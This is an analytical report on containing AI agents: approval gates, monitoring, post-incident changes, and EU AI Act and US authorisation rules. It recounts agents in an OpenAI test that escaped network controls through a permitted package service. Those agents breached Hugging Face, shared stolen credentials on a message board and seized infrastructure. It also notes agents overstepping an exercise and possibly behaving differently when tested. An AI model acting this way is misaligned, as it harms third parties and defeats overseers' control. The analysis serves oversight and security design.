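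| UK test, 25 July | About 3 days | Within an hour of the alert | At most 10 days for GitHub, which hosted the project | AISI found no real-world harm, though an agent briefly had access to an outsider's isolated test system |

AISI could attribute the activity quickly because the alert came from a machine it was using for the test. The 10 days for GitHub is an upper limit because AISI notified GitHub before publishing. Cyber Daily gives the publication date as 4 August.

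The agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not make that code secret again. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking tests.

### What a gate might have stopped

After the incident, OpenAI ran a preliminary test of its auto-review feature, which has a second model check riskier commands before they run. The test used recordings from the incident, and the feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI did not report how many harmless actions the feature would have stopped, and a recording cannot show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

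The rest of this comparison is inference. A gate that checked each outgoing action could have refused requests that used a stranger's credentials or uploaded files to Hugging Face, since the agents' tasks required neither. Checking all 17,600 recovered actions would have added less than two and a half minutes at the 8.3 milliseconds per action that the Aegis prototype typically took. A person who spent one minute on each action would have needed 293 hours.

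A gate that checked only the route would have been less effective. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service, which it had permission to use. The gate would have had to examine what the service was about to fetch and send. It would also have had to run on a separate system, because agents took control of the package service more than once. Even then, it might have missed the message board, since agents could post there with the permissions they needed to install software.

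Large numbers of agents also make small gaps in a gate more dangerous. If a gate stops 99 percent of harmful requests and 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 percent. A successful agent can then tell the others its method. If the gate instead halted the whole test after ten refusals, the chance of a success before then would be about 10 percent. Both figures are rough because real attempts would resemble one another and so would not be independent.

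In the UK test, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. A gate that approved GitHub as a destination would have let the malicious code through. A gate that allowed downloads but held new accounts, messages and code submissions for review could have stopped the main sequence early.

The Australian case would have been harder to stop with a gate at OpenAI. If the agent had permission to browse the web, its request could have looked like any other visit to a government website. The portal's operator was better placed to block the request, because it could know which files were not public.

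### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and removed the package service from the test environment. High-risk tests may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another system, except for a restricted service that supplies stored copies of pages. Two separate layers of network controls now surround these tests, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out.

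OpenAI has also expanded its use of models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

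OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it judged this after studying the attack, which probably made the signs easier to recognise. The rate of false alarms matters too. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, which would take ten hours to investigate at 30 minutes each.

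Monitoring that gives notice within 30 minutes is a fast form of audit, but the agents sometimes acted before a notice would have arrived. A Hugging Face server revealed its credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, and they were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A notice that took the full 30 minutes would have arrived after the agents had shared the credentials.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used and tightened controls on what can run on its servers. The attack had taken place largely over a weekend, and the company now alerts a staff member to serious warnings within minutes on any day of the week.

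AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access, and it is adding finer network controls. It is also checking that its tasks can be solved as intended, because faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that they had to go beyond the exercise. In addition, it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, so that it can do more than record them.

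## Official approval of agent systems in Europe and the United States

OpenAI and AISI chose their own remedies after the intrusions of 2026, but some organisations also need formal approval before they can use an agent. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. US federal agencies need an authorisation to operate for their information systems. Both procedures traditionally examine a system at one point in time, but an agent's supplier may replace the model a month later.

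### What the AI Act requires of logs

An agent's purpose mainly determines whether the Act's strictest rules apply to it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that high-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems intended for certain uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while the wholesaler's payment agent normally is not.

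General-purpose agents are harder to classify. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. But an office assistant with access to many tools might start comparing job candidates even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to this case because the Act's rule on changed purposes assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

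The Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market, or to monitoring by the deployer. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

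Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. These logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

The article does not mention hash chains, signatures, outside checkpoints or any other form of tamper evidence. It also does not require an entry for every action or a record of who permitted it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which an assessor could apply to the log, but does not specify how to protect a log.

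*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss failures in how people and an AI system divide their work, for example when nobody is sure who was supposed to check a result.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That minimum would have covered the 84 days before the Australian agency learned that an agent had opened its files, but not the 328 days between Snowden's first bulk download and his employer's report to the NSA.

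### Oversight without approval of each action

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

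Neither article explicitly requires a person or a gate to approve every action. A provider could try to comply by providing live monitoring and a stop button, but in the PocketOS case a person with a stop button would have had nine seconds to save the database. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so an assessor could still insist on prior approval for deletions, but would have to derive that demand from this general standard.

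Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule, under which two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration and border uses are exempt. This dual authorisation is why the log must identify the people who verified the result.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

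The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change it made to delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessment. Once the EU has cited a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider has to justify its own method.

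Two standards projects deal with logging. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The prefix "prEN" marks it as a European draft, and drafts do not create the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, circulated as a draft in 2025. An international standard does not create the presumption either unless Europe adopts and cites it.

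Until such standards are ready, one provider might offer a forward-secure log with outside checkpoints, while another might offer a text file that its administrators can edit. Both could claim to meet Article 12, and the assessor would have no agreed test for choosing between them.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Outside bodies assess many of the regulated products, but for most of the listed uses the provider does the conformity assessment itself. "Approval" in Europe can therefore mean a company's own declaration, which the authorities may challenge later. Knight Capital's chief executive similarly certified his own firm's controls.

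The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. As CERRE breaks down the definition, a change is substantial if it comes after the system is on the market or in use, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it affects either the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A customer or other third party that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

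CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews and attendance records, and has it analyse video recordings. These changes would probably be substantial. CERRE finds it less clear whether it would be a substantial change if the supplier replaced the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changed the system's accuracy. That depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

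The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn during use, if the provider determined and assessed the changes in advance. Replacing a model is a different kind of change, but the general definition also excludes planned changes. A provider could therefore include monthly replacements in its first assessment and set limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept such a plan for models that do not yet exist. CERRE wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to clarify when replacing a model counts as a substantial change.

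When a modified system needs a new assessment, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the EU's general guide to product rules. A fixed gate could therefore save work, but only if the provider can show that the new model does not affect it.

CERRE also says that changes to tools, system prompts, filters, safety thresholds and human oversight may affect compliance. Loosening a gate's policy could therefore require a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

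In its hospital example, one system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. An update to the first can make the second less reliable, even if nobody has changed the second. A gate that used a risk score from the agent's model would have the same weakness, because its decisions could change even if its code did not.

### The official who accepts the risk

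US federal agencies follow the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework. They prepare, categorise the system by the harm a failure could cause, select controls, implement them, assess whether they work, decide whether to authorise the system, and monitor it.

An authorisation to operate is a decision by a senior official, called the authorising official, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk to them. The official relies mainly on three documents:

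- The security and privacy plans describe the system and its controls. For an agent, they should cover the gate, the policy, the tools and the log.
- The assessment reports state which controls the assessors tested and what they found.
- The plan of action and milestones lists known weaknesses and when the agency will fix them, for example an access token that permits too much.

The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. The official may accept a known weakness because the agency needs the system, but has to consider harm to the public and other organisations as well as to the agency.

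In Europe, approval depends on whether a system meets legal requirements, while in the United States a named official decides whether to accept the risk of using it in a particular setting. If a second American agency wants to use the system, it can reuse the first agency's evidence, but its own official decides whether to accept the risk.

### Continuous authorisation

Authorisations have traditionally expired after a fixed period, often three years, and the agency then assembled a new package of evidence. Under ongoing authorisation, the agency instead monitors the controls often enough for the official to keep judging the risk. The official reviews the decision at set intervals and after events such as a breach or a significant change to the system.

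The US Defense Department has used a form of approval called continuous authorisation to operate since 2022. To qualify, a software team must continuously monitor its controls, actively defend against attacks, and use an approved method of developing software securely. An official approves the team's process and platform, so the team can release updates without seeking a separate authorisation for each one.

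In September 2025 the department announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It criticised its earlier process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new process puts more weight on automation and current monitoring data, and keeps the idea of continuous authorisation.

This approach suits ordinary software updates, for which a team can write tests with known right answers. Approving the process for an agent makes sense only if the tests can detect when a new model behaves worse than the old one.

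### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives reasons to doubt such tests. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the NSA, published the guidance in May. They warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, only partly reflect real conditions, and make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during a test.

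The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They also recommend controls both before and after an action:

| Before the action | During and after the action |
|---|---|
| A central policy decision point checks identity and permission for each request | Agents have no write access to logs |
| A person approves high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records | Several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs |
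| Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval | A person reviews any request to delete logs before it proceeds |

They warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Saltzer and Schroeder had also warned about reusing earlier decisions.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad access to company computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow the deletion, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A gate that held log deletions for review would allow the patch and stop the deletion. If the gate failed, the logs would still survive in a copy that the agent could not write to.

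The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents that use the same model may make the same mistake, so their approvals are less independent than they look. Two human approvers who share a compromised console have a similar problem.

The guidance creates no legal duty. It also gives no measurements of how well these controls work, so an authorising official cannot use it to estimate the remaining risk.

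### NIST's project on agents

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies to develop practical examples of security technology, published a concept paper that proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation and invited comments. Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper identified five focus areas but offered no implementation guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a wider initiative on agent standards the same month.

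An agency seeking approval for an agent in 2026 therefore had to adapt controls written for other kinds of software. According to Zhao, a separate NIST draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later. An agency that documented only what the draft covers would describe the model but omit the gate and the other controls around it.

Zhao suggests that the record of each run identify the version of the model, of the tool descriptions, and of each control, such as the approval gate. The assessor can then compare these versions with the approved ones to check a claim that the agent in use is the one the organisation documented.

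### A new model every month

Suppose a public agency uses an agent to read job applications, score candidates, book interviews and send emails. The agent takes about 60,000 actions a month. The supplier replaces the agent's model every month, but the gate and its policy stay the same. Under the policy, the agent may email only the address on an application, may not export files, and needs a recruiter's approval for each rejection.

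Let P be the set of actions that the gate permits, and B the set of actions that the agent could carry out without passing through the gate. Whatever the model proposes,

possible effects ⊆ P ∪ B

Every effect therefore comes from an action in P or B. Neither set depends on which model the supplier has installed. If every action in P is acceptable and B is empty, a new model cannot cause an unacceptable effect. Where small actions can add up to harm, P must describe permitted sequences as well as single actions.

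Both conditions are hard to meet. The gate permits any score for any candidate, so a new model could mark down older applicants without breaking a rule. The first approval relied on the old model to score fairly, so the assessor has to test whether the new model does too. B may also contain a path that nobody has noticed. A more capable model might find it, just as OpenAI's agents found a way out through the package service.

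If safety rests on logs and review, the agent can act without permission. The assessor then needs evidence that harmful actions are rare, or that staff can discover and reverse them in time. Suppose the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in harm. If n independent test tasks produce no harm, the requirement is:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This needs 2,995 tasks, and checking the results would take a person about 250 hours at five minutes each. The assessor cannot simply reuse those results for the next month's model, because they describe the old one. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which the six agencies doubt.

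Reviewing the agent's real actions may be too slow as well. Suppose the new model causes harm in one action in 1,000, or about 60 of the month's 60,000 actions. If staff check a random 1 percent, or 600 actions, there is roughly a 55 percent chance that they find none of the harmful ones. The supplier then installs another model, and the reviewers have to start again.

| What changes or could change | If safety rests on the gate | If safety rests on logs and review |
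|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Test for harm that the gate permits, such as unfair scores | Test for every kind of harm that the agent's access allows |
| Gate, policy and tools | Confirm that they match the approved versions | Confirm that the tools and the agent's access have not changed |
| Unrecorded or unchecked actions | Look again for paths around the gate, using the new model | Look for actions that leave no independent record |
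| The reviewers' work | Check that recruiters can handle the rejections awaiting approval | Check alerts, detection times and workload against the new model's behaviour |
| Recovery | Check it for harmful actions that the gate permits | Check that staff can still reverse each kind of harm in time |

The gate therefore reduces the monthly work most when the main danger is a forbidden action, such as exporting applicants' files, and helps less with the quality of the scores. That difference matters more under the AI Act, whose requirements include accuracy and data governance, than in a US authorisation that focuses on security and privacy.

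### Whether a small gate is easier to approve

An assessor can test a deterministic gate, which applies fixed rules, more thoroughly than a model. If a policy depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. Rhodes and Kang's prototype takes 1.1 milliseconds per decision, and at that speed a computer could test every combination in about 19 minutes. If the gate is a model, the assessor can only test a sample of its decisions, as Anthropic did with its classifier.

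Even after every combination has been run, someone has to decide whether the policy permits the right things, and that takes knowledge of recruitment, not of the gate's code. The number of combinations also grows quickly as facts are added. The same test with 40 yes-or-no facts would take about 38 years, so the assessor would have to reason about the rules or divide them into independent parts.

The tools a gate permits can matter more than the length of its code. A 500-line gate that permits "run a Python program" permits almost anything. Even a narrow tool can change after approval if its supplier updates it. The six agencies therefore recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and regularly checking that they are still secure.

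The assessor must also examine every path around the gate, including stored passwords, network connections, administrators' accounts and other companies' interfaces. A small gate at PocketOS would have been easy to analyse but would not have stopped the agent's direct request to Railway. Anderson's requirement that a gate be small is of little use unless the system always invokes the gate.

The claim is therefore right about the gate itself, but the first approval of the whole system may take longer than for a system that relies on logs. Suppose the gate and the paths around it take 400 hours to assess, and each new model adds 40. A system that relies on logs takes 100 hours at first and 250 more for each new model. After one new model, the system with the gate has taken 440 hours to assess and the one with logs 350. After two, the system with the gate has taken less time in total, 480 hours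 compared with 600.

This saving depends on the gate, the tools and the agent's access staying the same. An agency that buys an agent as a hosted service may not be able to stop the supplier from changing them along with the model. Its contract would need to require notice of such changes, and attestation could show which versions were running.
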